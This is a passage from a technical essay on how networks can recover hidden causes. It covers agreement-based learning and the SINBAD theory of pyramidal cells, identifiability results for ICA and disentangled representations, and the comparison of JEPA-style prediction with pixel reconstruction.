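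The objective may be sound but hard to maximize. In *Learning Curves for Mutual Information Maximization*, Urbanczik (2003) showed for a general model of the data that, with large samples, maximizing the mutual information between two networks recognises the structure in their inputs. In practice, training can stall. cybertronai's *Random-dot stereograms (Imax)*, an undated reproduction of the 1992 experiment with one-dimensional strips of dots, began with an ordinary two-layer network on raw pixels, and its score stayed near zero for 1,500 passes. The network learned only after its builders added products of left and right pixels to the inputs, which makes matching the two pictures much easier.

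### One cell with several dendrites

In SINBAD, the theory of the cortex introduced earlier, a single pyramidal cell carries out this kind of search. Favorov and Ryder say the cell searches for different but highly correlated functions of separate sets of inputs. Pyramidal cells make up 70% to 80% of the neurons in the cerebral cortex, and each receives thousands of connections on its dendrites, the branches that collect its inputs. Each main dendrite combines its inputs into a level of activity and passes this to the cell body, and the cell's output depends on the dendrites' combined contributions.

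Ryder explains the learning rule in terms of equal shares. On a cell with five main dendrites, each dendrite adjusts its connections until it consistently contributes a fifth of the output. If dᵢ is the activity of one dendrite, n the number of dendrites and y their total, the adjustments reduce the gap

y/n − dᵢ

The name stands for "Set of INteracting BAckpropagating Dendrites", after the mechanism by which the dendrites are supposed to influence each other.

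Suppose one dendrite of a cell has a connection from a detector of green balls, and the cell's other dendrite has one from a detector of whistles. When a ball and a whistle happen to occur together, each dendrite contributes 40 units and neither connection changes. If a ball then appears alone, the total is 40 and an equal share is 20, so the ball dendrite is 20 units too high and the whistle dendrite is 20 too low. The rule weakens the ball connection. When a whistle sounds alone, the whistle connection weakens for the same reason. As long as either connection has any strength, the dendrites will keep failing to match, because neither event predicts the other.

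If a beak detector also connects to one dendrite and a feather detector to the other, these connections can grow strong without causing mismatches, because beaks and feathers occur together. The connections for balls and whistles shrink to zero. The cell comes to respond to birds, although none of its inputs is a bird detector.

In Ryder's other example, the dendrites have to combine their inputs. One dendrite receives connections from detectors for birds and George Washington, and the other from detectors for roundness and silveriness. An American quarter has Washington on one side and a bird on the other, so only one of them is visible at a time. The dendrites can match if one computes "bird XOR Washington", which is true when exactly one of the two is present, and the other computes "round AND silvery". The table below shows these computations for the coin and, for comparison, three other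 things.

| In view | Bird | Washington | Round | Silvery | Bird XOR Washington | Round AND silvery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter, bird side | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Quarter, Washington side | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Orange | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spoon | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pigeon | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the coin's two sides, the orange and the spoon are equally common, either detector on one dendrite has a correlation of only 0.33 with either detector on the other, but the two functions match perfectly and the cell responds to quarters. The example ignores the pigeon. If it is as common as the rest, the correlation between the functions falls to 0.67, and the cell would need more inputs to tell live birds from engraved ones. This is possible in principle, since real dendrites have thousands of inputs.

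The step from matching dendrites to a hidden cause rests on a claim about the world: consistent correlations are hardly ever accidental. Ryder calls whatever explains them a source of correlation. Beaks go with feathers because birds share an evolutionary history, and the features of a quarter go together because of how the coin is made. A cell that has found the correlated features will therefore tend to respond to their source. (What such a cell represents, and when its response counts as an error, is a separate dispute between Ryder and Usher.)

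Most of a cortical cell's inputs come from other cortical cells rather than from the senses. Once one cell responds reliably to fur, its output can help a second cell become tuned to cats, and the second can help a third become tuned to mice. A cell may start with a faint correlation between a few inputs and gradually pick up more regularities that involve the same source. Across the network, the connections between cells come to mirror the relations between the sources.

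### What an explicit cause is good for

Favorov and Ryder objected that learning is harder when a network leaves a cause implicit, and the photographs of the cup and the lamp show how much harder. Suppose someone off camera reaches left whenever the cup is on the left. A network with a cup variable can learn this as a link between two variables. In the network with a match variable and a lamp variable, reaching is uncorrelated with either one. The person reaches left when both variables are 1 or both are 0, so the network has to consider the pair. With 100 internal variables, there are 100 single variables to try but 4,950 pairs, and the network must repeat this search for every other regularity that involves the cup.

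One source also supports many predictions. If ten features of birds all go together, a network that associates features pair by pair needs 45 links between them. A cell tuned to birds needs ten, one for each feature, and a new feature requires one more link rather than ten. Ryder thinks this is why natural selection would have favoured such cells. Each cell has many independent lines of evidence for the same thing, and each line it picks up makes the next easier to pick up.

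A system with several lines of evidence can fill in what is missing. In Ryder's example, a cell tuned to tigers responds even when only the animal's twitching tail or footprint is visible. Other cells that respond to the tiger's presence can make up for the missing view. But when an input is absent for a long time, its dendrite repeatedly fails to match the others and learns to ignore that input, so the cell gradually loses one of its lines of evidence.

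These are good reasons to want a variable for the cause, but they don't all favour learning it through agreement. A generative model with a suitable latent variable can fill in a hidden tiger too. A system can also sometimes learn what it needs from variables that mix causes. Hinton's digit classifier performed well with features that nobody had shown to correspond to single causes. Explicit variables for causes should help most when a system has few examples, or has to learn many things about the same cause.

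### Agreement without the right cause

A constant output is the cheapest kind of agreement. Yuille, Smirnakis and Xu, in *Bayesian Self-Organization*, explain why maximizing mutual information avoids it. For two outputs,

I(d_a; d_b) = H(d_a) + H(d_b) − H(d_a, d_b)

where H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable something is. If each output is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, and the two always match, each of the three terms is 1 bit and so is I. If both outputs are always 0, every term is zero and I is zero as well. To score highly, the outputs have to keep varying while remaining predictable from each other.

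As Ryder states it, the SINBAD matching rule has no such term, and a cell whose dendrites are always silent satisfies it perfectly. Ryder guards against this with a separate growth process. A cell that has found no correlation has low activity and extends its dendrites to reach new inputs. If it still finds no correlation, it eventually degenerates, which would remove silent cells.

A shared artefact is harder to exclude than a constant because it varies. In the cybertronai reproduction, modules whose strips had a few border dots in common could agree by using those dots, without extracting depth. The reproduction therefore gave each module its own random dots, so that the strips shared only disparity. Nobody can control natural images this precisely. If a camera's exposure drifts, every patch brightens together, and two modules could agree by tracking the exposure, which is a real cause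 of the pixels but isn't part of the scene.

Yuille and colleagues treat agreement as one example of a prior assumption about the world, in this case that neighbouring patches have nearly the same depth. Their method trains a network until the distribution of its outputs matches the prior, as measured by KL divergence. They warn that the method may fail when the signal and the distractors have similar distributions. If the lighting changed across a scene as gradually as the depth, a prior that specified only gradual change could not separate them. A good match after training therefore wouldn't show that the output is depth, although a poor match would suggest that the prior is wrong.

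The best defence against shared artefacts is to choose views that have little in common except the cause of interest. Exposure, for example, affects every patch of a photograph but not touch. Using more views also helps, since an artefact that reaches two of a cell's five dendrites won't make the other three agree. Testing on new material, as Stone did, can reveal an artefact found only in the training images.

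Even when the views share only one cause, the modules may not recover it in full. cybertronai ran the reproduction five times from different starting weights. The modules agreed strongly every time, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.94. In three runs the output tracked disparity, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.80. In the fourth it tracked mainly the size of the disparity and lost the direction, so it did not distinguish near from far. In the fifth it mixed the two. The run that lost the direction had the strongest agreement, so choosing a run by agreement alone would have selected it.

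When the views share several causes, the modules may agree on a mixture of them. Suppose two patches both carry information about depth and about the brightness of a lamp. Each cause has a variance of 1, and every reading of it has independent noise with a variance of 0.25. Two modules that output depth score 1.58 bits on Becker and Hinton's objective, as before. Two modules that output (depth + brightness)/√2 have the same signal and noise variances, so they also score 1.58 bits. But if the noise variance of the brightness readings rises to 1, brightness scores only 0.79 bits and the equal mixture 1.04, while depth still scores 1.58, so training would favour depth on its own.

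Maximizing agreement keeps whatever the views share most reliably, however little it contributes to the pixels, whereas principal component analysis keeps whatever varies most. In this example, maximizing agreement separates the causes when one appears more clearly than the other, but not when both appear equally clearly.

Agreement also misses any cause that affects only one view. If the cup lies wholly within one patch and the lamp lights both, two modules can agree about the lamp but not about the cup. Becker and Hinton acknowledge this limitation: their procedure does not capture whatever is not coherent across space, whereas other methods try to capture as much of the input as possible.

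A system could still find the cup by comparing other views, because the cup stays on the table from one moment to the next and a hand can feel it. But each comparison has to suit the cause. Eglen and colleagues found that their network could learn a disparity that cycled every 40 patches instead of every 1,000, but only after they shortened the half-life of its local average from 32 patches to 2 or 3. Stone suggests giving different units different time scales, so that some will suit any reasonably smooth rate of change. The system would still miss a brief event that leaves no trace in any other view, whereas training an encoder to reconstruct everything favors keeping it.

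### Doubts about the mechanism

Usher doubts that the cortex uses SINBAD's particular learning rule. The rule requires each dendrite to calculate its equal share of the cell's output, which is the total output divided by the number of dendrites. Usher points out that the number of dendrites is not locally available to each dendrite, and that it changes as dendrites grow or degenerate.

If a cell loses one of its five dendrites but its learning rule still divides by five, each remaining dendrite adjusts towards a fifth of the total. These four shares can add up to the total only if it is zero, so the activity dwindles. If the cell gains a sixth dendrite instead, the six shares add up to more than the total and the activity keeps growing.

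One reply is to separate the search for agreement from the learning rule that carries it out. *Sinbad Automation Of Scientific Process*, which applies the method to finding hidden factors in scientific data, counts it as a major advantage that the method doesn't depend on a particular learning algorithm. Usher likewise allows that the principles may hold even if networks or groups of cells, rather than single pyramidal neurons, carry them out. In *Feedforward extraction of behaviorally significant information by neocortical columns*, Favorov and Kursun describe the general idea, that the cortex selects features with a predictable relationship to their context, as the prevailing view. But this reply protects the idea of agreement by giving up the claim about dendrites that made SINBAD a distinctive theory of the cell.

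Usher also suspects that SINBAD is worse at completing patterns than simpler models such as Hopfield networks, which store patterns and restore a whole one from a part. The quarter example suggests why this might be so. If glare hides the coin's colour, "round AND silvery" is false, so that dendrite contributes nothing even though the coin is plainly round. A dendrite that added up its inputs would still be at half strength. Ryder holds that several functions can overlap on one dendrite and that whole populations of cells tune to the same source, which would leave plenty of other evidence for the coin. That answers the objection if training does produce such overlapping functions. Comparing the two kinds of network on the same incomplete patterns would be a direct test.

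SINBAD's ability to learn complicated functions could count against it as a theory of the brain. Usher argues that the cortex is unlikely to use an algorithm that can learn categories too complex for people and animals. People watching the planets, for example, probably couldn't work out the solar system without computers and a knowledge of gravity. Usher therefore proposes comparing the network's course of learning with that of infants, including which categories they fail to learn.

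## Whether matching the inputs fixes the hidden causes

A defender of generative models could reply that a learner doesn't need to look for agreement between views. If a model gives every input its true probability, so that the KL divergence from data to model is zero, its latent variables may have to be the true causes. That would follow if every model with a perfect fit had the same latent variables, but not if models with different latent variables could fit equally well.

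A model is identifiable if all versions of it that fit the data equally well have the same latent variables, up to a stated ambiguity. *Beyond ICA* (Wu, 2026) treats identifiability as a question about the population, taking the exact distribution of the inputs as known, so more data of the same kind can't make an unidentifiable model identifiable.

Some ambiguity is harmless. No set of photographs could settle whether the lamp should be variable 1 or variable 2, or whether to measure its position in metres or feet. Write s₁, …, s_d for the hidden causes and z₁, …, z_d for the learned latent variables. Under component-wise identifiability,

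z_j = ψ_j(s_π(j))

where π reorders the causes and each ψ_j is an invertible function of a single number, such as a change of units. Each latent variable then tracks one cause. Under linear identifiability,

z = Ms + c

where M is an invertible matrix and c a fixed shift. Together the latent variables hold everything about the causes, but each one may be a weighted mixture of several. If M turns two independent causes of equal variance through 45 degrees, a linear readout recovers both perfectly, so R² is 1, yet each latent variable has a correlation of only 0.71 with each cause. Li and colleagues also define a block-wise version, in which each group of latent variables corresponds to one group of causes but can mix the causes inside it.

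### Rotating the latent variables

Moran and Aragam describe a general way to build a rival model. Take a decoder g and latent variables z, apply any invertible function m to the latent variables, and have the new decoder undo m before it does what the old one did:

g(z) = g(m⁻¹(m(z)))

The rival model has latent variables m(z) and produces the same inputs with the same probabilities as the original model. It counts as a rival only if the modeller's assumptions allow both its decoder and the distribution of m(z). The modeller can therefore exclude it by restricting the latent distribution or the decoder, or by collecting extra data that the rival would predict incorrectly.

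In the most common set-up the latent variables are independent and Gaussian (that is, they follow bell curves), with mean 0 and variance 1. For two of them the density is

q(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp( −(z₁² + z₂²)/2 )

which depends only on the distance from the origin. A rotation leaves that distance alone. The rotated variables

z₁′ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2
z₂′ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

are therefore independent Gaussians too, and a decoder that first turns them back gives every input the same probability as before. Moran and Aragam point out that factor analysis with Gaussian factors has infinitely many equally likely solutions for this reason, and that a standard variational autoencoder isn't identifiable either.

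The obvious remedy is to give the latent variables some other distribution. If z₁ and z₂ are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, their possible values fill a square, and a square turned through 45 degrees no longer matches the original. But a flexible decoder allows a detour:

1. Replace each value with the Gaussian value that has the same share of its distribution below it.
2. Rotate the pair of Gaussian values.
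3. Convert each result back to the number between 0 and 1 that has the same share below it.

The first and last steps change each variable separately, so they can't make independent variables dependent. The rotation also keeps the variables independent because they are Gaussian at that point. The new pair is spread over the square as evenly as the old one.

For the point (0.9, 0.5), the first step gives (1.28, 0), because 90% of a standard Gaussian lies below 1.28 and half lies below 0. Rotation gives (0.91, −0.91), and converting back gives (0.82, 0.18). If only the second variable changes, from 0.5 to 0.9, the three steps give (1.28, 1.28), (1.81, 0) and (0.97, 0.50). Changing one of the old variables has therefore changed both new ones.

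*Kinks vs. Smoothness* (Manring and Huang, 2026) credits constructions of this kind to a 1999 paper by Hyvärinen and Pajunen. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) uses one to prove a theorem about two or more independent latent variables with any densities. Infinitely many invertible functions preserve the variables' joint distribution while making every new variable depend on every old one almost everywhere. Applying such a function to the causes gives a second model with the same distribution of inputs. If a method finds variables that perfectly match the causes in the first model, those variables are completely mixed relative to the causes in the second. The method receives only the inputs, so it can't be right about both models.

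Independence is an even weaker guide than this suggests. In the early 1950s the mathematician Georges Darmois found a recipe that turns almost any pair of measurements into independent variables. Gresele and colleagues give its general form in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021). For two measurements it is

y₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁)
y₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁)

Here y₂ is the rank of x₂ among cases with the same x₁. These ranks are spread evenly for every value of x₁, so y₂ is independent of y₁. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018), call the consequence absurd because any observed variable could count as a cause if independence were the only test. For the two sensors in the earlier example, if the causes are Gaussian, one "cause" would be the first sensor's reading and the other would be x₂ − 0.8x₁, up to a change of scale.

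### An experiment with 12,600 autoencoders

The theorem covers arbitrary data, so training methods might still succeed on the data sets people use. By 2018 researchers had several variants of the variational autoencoder that were meant to give each cause its own latent variable, a goal they called disentanglement. These variants add a penalty that pushes the latent variables towards independence. Locatello and colleagues trained 12,600 networks, using six such methods at six penalty strengths on seven data sets, with 50 random starting points for each combination. They knew the true causes of every image, so they could grade the networks on six measures of disentanglement.

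One of these, the mutual information gap, is the difference between the amounts of information that the two most informative latent variables carry about a cause, divided by the entropy of that cause. The cup network from the opening example scores 1 for the lamp, which has a variable of its own, and 0 for the cup, which has none. Its average is 0.5, although the pair determines the scene completely.

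On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random starting point accounted for the rest. A lucky run with a bad setting often scored higher than an unlucky run with a good one. Nobody could have identified the lucky runs without labels, because reconstruction error, the evidence lower bound and similar scores had no consistent relation to disentanglement. Settings chosen on one data set did at least as well on another as a random choice in 59% of trials, and in 55% when the disentanglement measure changed too.

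Increasing the penalty made latent values sampled from the encoder's distribution less correlated, as intended. But researchers normally use the mean of that distribution as the representation, and for most of the methods the means became more correlated.

The experiment is now old, and it used toy-like images and methods that were given only those images. A longer version of the paper, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), reports that the measures used to grade the networks do not always agree on which ones are disentangled. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) adds that each measure relies on assumptions about how the causes are distributed, how many latent variables there are and how large the sample is. Locatello and colleagues concluded from the theorem and the experiment together that recovering the causes requires explicit assumptions about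 both the model and the data, and that conclusion has lasted.

### Causes that are not Gaussian

The oldest successful assumption is that the mixing is linear and the causes are not Gaussian. Independent component analysis (ICA) then looks for weighted sums of the inputs that are independent of each other, not merely uncorrelated.

For the two sensors, x₁ = 2s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₁ + 2s₂, principal component analysis gave the sum and difference of the causes. Rescaled to variance 1, these are (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2, which differ from the causes only by a turn of 45 degrees. If the causes are Gaussian, the data cannot reveal that turn. If each cause is instead spread evenly between −√3 and √3, which also gives it a variance of 1, the sum and difference are still uncorrelated but no longer independent. When the sum is at its maximum, both causes must be at theirs, so the difference must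 be zero.

Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, shows how a learner can find the right angle from a quantity called excess kurtosis. For a variable with mean 0 and variance 1, it is the average fourth power minus 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian and −1.2 for an even spread. For a mixture w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ with w₁² + w₂² = 1,

kurt(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂) = w₁⁴ kurt(s₁) + w₂⁴ kurt(s₂)

The sum and the difference each have w₁² = w₂² = ½, so their kurtosis is −0.6. Rotating the axes until the kurtosis is as far from zero as possible brings it to −1.2, and at that angle the variables are the causes. If the causes are Gaussian, the kurtosis is 0 at every angle, so it can't be used to find them.

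Maximizing likelihood gives the same angle. A model that treats the sum and difference as independent uses at least log₂ e − 1, or about 0.44, more bits than necessary for every pair of readings, even if it gets the distribution of each exactly right. A model built on the causes needs no extra bits, so here the reconstruction standard does lead to the causes.

The theorem behind this goes back to Pierre Comon in 1994. In Forré's version, the same inputs have two descriptions, x = As + μ and x = Bz + ν, and three things hold:

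- A and B are invertible d × d matrices, so there are as many sensors as causes and no noise.
- The variables s₁, …, s_d are independent of each other and none is constant, and the same is true of z₁, …, z_d.
- At most one of s₁, …, s_d is Gaussian.

Then

B = APΛ and s = PΛz + c

where P is a matrix that reorders the variables, Λ rescales each one by a non-zero amount, and c is a fixed shift. If all the variables have mean 0 and variance 1, only their order and their signs remain open.

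The proof uses the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, which is discussed in *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021). If two weighted sums of independent variables are independent, then any variable that appears in both sums must be Gaussian. Each latent variable z_j is a weighted sum of the causes, so a non-Gaussian cause can appear in only one z_j. That leaves at most one cause, a Gaussian one, that might appear in several. Because the map from s to z is invertible, one latent variable must consist of the Gaussian cause alone. That cause can't also appear in another latent variable, because the two would then be correlated. So every latent variable contains exactly one cause.

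For the sensors, this selects the code (2x₁ − x₂)/3 and (2x₂ − x₁)/3, which reconstruction error gave no reason to prefer. Learning doesn't require knowing the causes' exact distributions. Practical algorithms start from a guessed density, and Forré derives how wrong the guess can be before the algorithm stops converging to the correct solution. Forré also proves a version of the result that allows Gaussian noise in the sensors, provided that no cause contains a Gaussian part that could be mistaken for noise.

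If the mixing can take any nonlinear form, knowing that the causes are non-Gaussian is no longer enough to identify them. Whatever the shape of their distributions, the causes can be converted to Gaussian values, rotated, and converted back, which mixes them without changing the distribution of the inputs. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) therefore concludes that no assumption about the shape of these distributions is enough by itself to make nonlinear ICA identifiable.

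### Data from changing conditions

Extra data can rule out a wrong model of the causes that fits a single data set. Suppose two independent causes are Gaussian, and s₁ has a variance of 1 by day and 4 by night, while s₂ always has a variance of 1. By day, (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2 are independent. By night, their covariance is (4 − 1)/2, or 1.5. Anyone who knows when each reading was taken can therefore reject a model that treats these two mixtures as the independent causes.

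The time of day here is an auxiliary variable, something the learner observes alongside the input. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner showed that such a variable can make the causes identifiable even when they are mixed in an unknown, nonlinear way. As *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) summarises the requirements, the causes have to be independent once the auxiliary variable is known, and that variable has to change their distributions enough. For d Gaussian latent variables, Wu puts the variation needed at more than 2d conditions, which would mean at least 21 for the ten causes of the spotlit scenes described earlier.

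Segments of a recording can serve as the conditions if the causes behave differently from one segment to the next. Much of the 2026 work is an attempt to relax the requirement that the causes be independent, since real causes influence each other. *Causal Representation Learning with Instantaneous and Lagged Relations via Nonstationarity* (2026) has a theorem for latent variables that influence one another at the same moment and after a delay. Allowing this raises the amount of variation needed from 2d to 2d plus the number of same-moment links. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026), a survey, describes a related result for linear Gaussian causes whose influences on each other vary with the context. These causes can be recovered up to order and scale, but only if there is a reference condition in which they don't influence each other.

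An intervention is a change of conditions that an experimenter imposes on a chosen cause. It leaves an unusually clear trace. In the two-sensor example with Gaussian causes of variance 1, the inverse of the covariance matrix, which statisticians call the precision matrix, is ⅑ [[5, −4], [−4, 5]]. If an experimenter raises the variance of s₁ to 4, it becomes ¹⁄₃₆ [[8, −10], [−10, 17]]. The first minus the second is

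¹⁄₁₂ [[4, −2], [−2, 1]]

Every entry of this matrix comes from multiplying two entries of the single direction (2, −1), and 2x₁ − x₂ equals 3s₁. The comparison has therefore isolated s₁, the cause that the experimenter changed, even though both causes are Gaussian and ordinary ICA could not separate them.

Moran and Aragam describe how Squires and colleagues used this idea in 2023 to recover which latent causes influence which, given interventions that cut each latent cause off from its own causes. Squires and colleagues also proved that the task is impossible in general with fewer than one intervention per cause, even when the mixing is linear. Buchholz and colleagues extended the positive result to nonlinear mixing of Gaussian causes. Without the assumption that the causes influence each other linearly, the known results require at least two interventions per cause. *Linear Causal Representation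 Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) works with data from at least d environments in the linear case, and stresses that its guarantee, like most in the field, holds only in the limit of infinite data. Noise can also spoil recovery, as it did in Gamella and colleagues' light tunnel.

### Paired views

Pairs of inputs help identify the hidden causes when some of those causes stay fixed within each pair. If we photograph the cup, move the lamp, and photograph the cup again, a variable for the cup has the same value in both pictures, while the match variable flips. Requiring some of the latent variables to stay constant within each pair therefore excludes models that mix the cup into every variable.

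A learner usually recovers the causes that stay fixed within pairs as a group, without separating them. If the cup's position and colour are both constant within every pair, so is any mixture of the two, and the pairs provide no basis for telling them apart. Moran and Aragam mention work that uses several kinds of alteration, each of which leaves a different set of causes unchanged. If two of these sets share only one cause, a learner may be able to isolate it.

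### Restricting the mixing

Another strategy is to leave the data as they are and assume more about how causes produce inputs. Suppose there are four sensors, two that respond only to s₁ and two that respond only to s₂. After a rotation, all four would depend on both latent variables, so assuming that each latent variable has its own sensors rules out the rotation. Moran and Aragam call such sensors anchor features, and report proofs that they identify latent causes in linear models and, with further assumptions, in nonlinear ones. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) relies on a similar pattern for causes that take a limited number of values, and argues that the requirement is less strict than it looks when there are very many observed items. That is plausible for a long questionnaire but harder to believe for a photograph, where the lamp affects nearly every pixel.

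Weaker kinds of sparsity can also be enough to identify the hidden causes. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) shows that independent causes are identifiable component by component, without an auxiliary variable, if the pattern of which causes affect which inputs meets certain sparsity conditions.

Wu's 2026 result requires no labels or sparsity. It assumes that the latent variables form several Gaussian clusters and that the decoder is piecewise affine, meaning that it applies a different linear rule, plus a shift, in each region of the latent space. Networks of rectified linear units, which are very common, are piecewise affine. Having several clusters helps because rotating a set of unequal clusters generally changes it, while rotating a single round Gaussian does not. If no affine change of coordinates maps the clusters onto themselves, and the boundaries between regions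 meet certain conditions, the inputs determine the clusters and the decoder up to one affine map, a property called linear identifiability. If the latent variables are also independent within each cluster, then under further conditions only their order, scale and shift remain undetermined.

Manring and Huang take the opposite approach and assume a real analytic decoder and causes whose density has a kink. Their main example is the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak in the middle. Real analytic means that near every point a Taylor series reproduces the function exactly, as it does for networks built from tanh units. An analytic change of variables that preserved the distribution would have to map each kink onto a kink, and they prove that only reordering, sign changes and shifts can do this. The change of variables that goes through Gaussian values fails here because its first step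 has a kink, so it isn't analytic.

They acknowledge that analytic networks can approximate the detour as closely as anyone likes on a bounded region, so the theorem has little practical force for some distributions with bounded values. A network could match the inputs almost perfectly and still get the hidden causes wrong.

### Assumptions that the inputs can and cannot contradict

These results show that a perfect fit doesn't guarantee the true causes, but not that we should give up on fitting the inputs. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner obtained identifiability by training their networks with contrastive learning, without a generative model. Khemakhem and colleagues later obtained it with the same kind of auxiliary variable in a variational autoencoder, which maximizes a bound on the likelihood. In both cases, identifiability came from the assumptions about how the data arose, together with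 the extra data. The choice between reconstructing the input and predicting something else therefore matters less than the two camps tend to think.

This is reassuring only to the extent that the assumptions are true, and the inputs can test only some of them. Linear ICA's assumptions can be refuted this way. If the mixing is really nonlinear, or the causes are correlated, the best linear unmixing may leave variables that are still dependent, and a learner can measure that dependence without observing the causes. The 0.44 bits in the example above would also show up in the likelihood of new data. With unrestricted nonlinear mixing, testing for dependence is uninformative because Darmois's recipe yields independent variables whatever the causes were.

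A false assumption can also produce a single, stable, wrong answer. Gresele and colleagues suggest that causes influence the input in separate ways, which they formalise by requiring the effects of small changes in different causes to be at right angles. This excludes Darmois's construction and some other rivals, but identifiability has not yet been fully proved. In the two-sensor example, s₁ moves the sensors in the direction (2, 1) and s₂ in the direction (1, 2), which are not at right angles. With Gaussian causes, a learner that required right angles would settle on the sum and the difference instead of s₁ and s₂, and would get the same result on every repetition. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) accordingly treats identifiability as a statement about what can be recovered from the evidence, not about which entities exist.

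Interventions carry a similar risk. Suppose an experimenter intends to change only s₁, but the apparatus changes the variance of s₁ + s₂ and not that of s₁ − s₂. With Gaussian causes, the difference between the precision matrices again comes from a single direction, now (1, 1), and the method identifies the sum as a cause. The experimenter couldn't detect the mistake from the sensor readings and would have to inspect the apparatus.

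Even specialists can find it hard to tell whether a set of assumptions is strong enough. In 2021 Wang and Jordan published a theorem stating that representations with independent support are identifiable component by component if their values are bounded. Independent support means that every value of one latent variable can occur with every value of the others. *On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues, 2021) gave a counterexample. It starts with two causes spread evenly over a square that runs from −1 to 1 in each direction, with a circle of radius 0.9 around the square's centre. Points outside the circle stay where they are. Each point inside is rotated about the centre by 3.6 radians times its distance from the circle's edge, so points near the edge barely move and points near the centre turn by about half a revolution. The resulting swirl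 looks smooth and still fills the square evenly, but it mixes the two causes. Wang and Jordan added an assumption to exclude such cases. Ghosh and colleagues replied that this assumption constrains how two candidate representations relate to each other, not how the data arose, and that it was unclear how far it could be tested.

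## Recovering causes without reconstructing the input

The proofs about changing conditions and interventions do not require a decoder, but they do require extra information about how the data arose. The joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022, also has no decoder, but it trains on ordinary images or video. It learns to predict the representation of one part of the data from that of another. Becker and Hinton's depth modules, which learned by predicting each other's outputs, were forerunners.

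### How a JEPA learns

*Converge to Surprise* (2026) describes I-JEPA, the version for still images. Training divides an image into a grid of patches and picks several target blocks at random. It also picks a context block and removes any patches that overlap a target. A context encoder turns the remaining patches into a representation. A predictor uses this representation and a target block's position to predict the target's representation. A separate target encoder computes the representation that the prediction should match.

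In the video version, V-JEPA, the loss is

‖ p( f(x_visible) ) − f̄(x_hidden) ‖₁

where f is the context encoder, p the predictor, f̄ the target encoder, and the bars mean the sum of absolute differences. The loss contains no pixel error. Constant outputs would again make it zero, so a JEPA needs some protection against this collapse. V-JEPA does not train its target encoder directly, but sets its weights to a running average of the context encoder's. LeJEPA, a 2025 design by Randall Balestriero and LeCun, instead adds a penalty that pushes the distribution of the codes towards a Gaussian with the same variance in every direction.

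JEPA's designers dropped reconstruction because they considered predicting every pixel a waste of capacity. If the cup stands in front of a flickering screen, a network that predicts pixels has to use capacity on the flicker, even if the flicker is unpredictable. A JEPA can avoid predicting the flicker by leaving it out of its representation.

Balestriero and LeCun (2024) give quantitative evidence for this argument in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*. They computed the principal components of a set of small photographs, kept only some of the components in each picture, and trained a classifier on the result. The classifier identified 45% of new pictures correctly using the top components, which held 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% using the bottom components, which held only 20%. (The two sets overlap.) Autoencoders learn the top components first,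 as in the large linear networks that Golikov and colleagues studied. Because the variance of natural images falls exponentially from one component to the next, autoencoders learn the features most useful for recognition very late in training.

Balestriero and LeCun also trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in whether the objective included a classification term. At the same reconstruction error, accuracy on ten classes of photographs ranged from 50% to almost 90%. Reconstruction error is therefore a poor measure of how useful the code is for recognition, just as it does not determine what each hidden unit computes in a linear autoencoder.

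For images without backgrounds, the directions that were good for reconstruction were also good for classification. On more realistic images, hiding patches and training the autoencoder to fill them in reduced the conflict between the two goals, whereas adding Gaussian noise provably makes no difference in the linear case. The 2024 results are therefore much stronger evidence against plain reconstruction than against using pixels as a target.

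### Predicting pixels or representations

In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) borrowed a test from research on infants. They showed networks matched pairs of videos. One video in each pair contained an impossible event, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never reappears. At each moment the network predicted what would come next, and the researchers used the size of its error as a measure of surprise. A network passed if its error was larger for the impossible video.

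V-JEPA passed on 98% of pairs in one collection, 66% in another and 62% in a third, compared with 50% for guessing. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks. A smaller V-JEPA trained on 128 hours of unique video still scored above 70% on every property tested in the collection where V-JEPA did best. This looks like good evidence that V-JEPA tracks causes, because a ball behind a screen is a cause that no current pixel shows.

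The comparison is not quite fair to pixel prediction, though. Garrido and colleagues acknowledge that the two networks had different training data and somewhat different objectives. The test also measured each network's prediction error in its own output space. A missing ball changes few pixels, so a pixel predictor could have an internal variable for the ball and still show little extra error. V-JEPA itself was close to chance on collisions and on whether solid objects can pass through each other.

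A later result supports pixel reconstruction. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training*, trained Pixio, a masked autoencoder, on two billion web images using only pixel error. They suspected that earlier masked autoencoders were poorly designed. In one with 32 encoder layers, the most useful features appeared as early as the 20th, probably because the decoder was too small and the later encoder layers were reconstructing pixels in its place. Hiding single patches also let the network copy from neighbouring ones. Yang and colleagues therefore made the decoder deeper and hid blocks of four by four patches.

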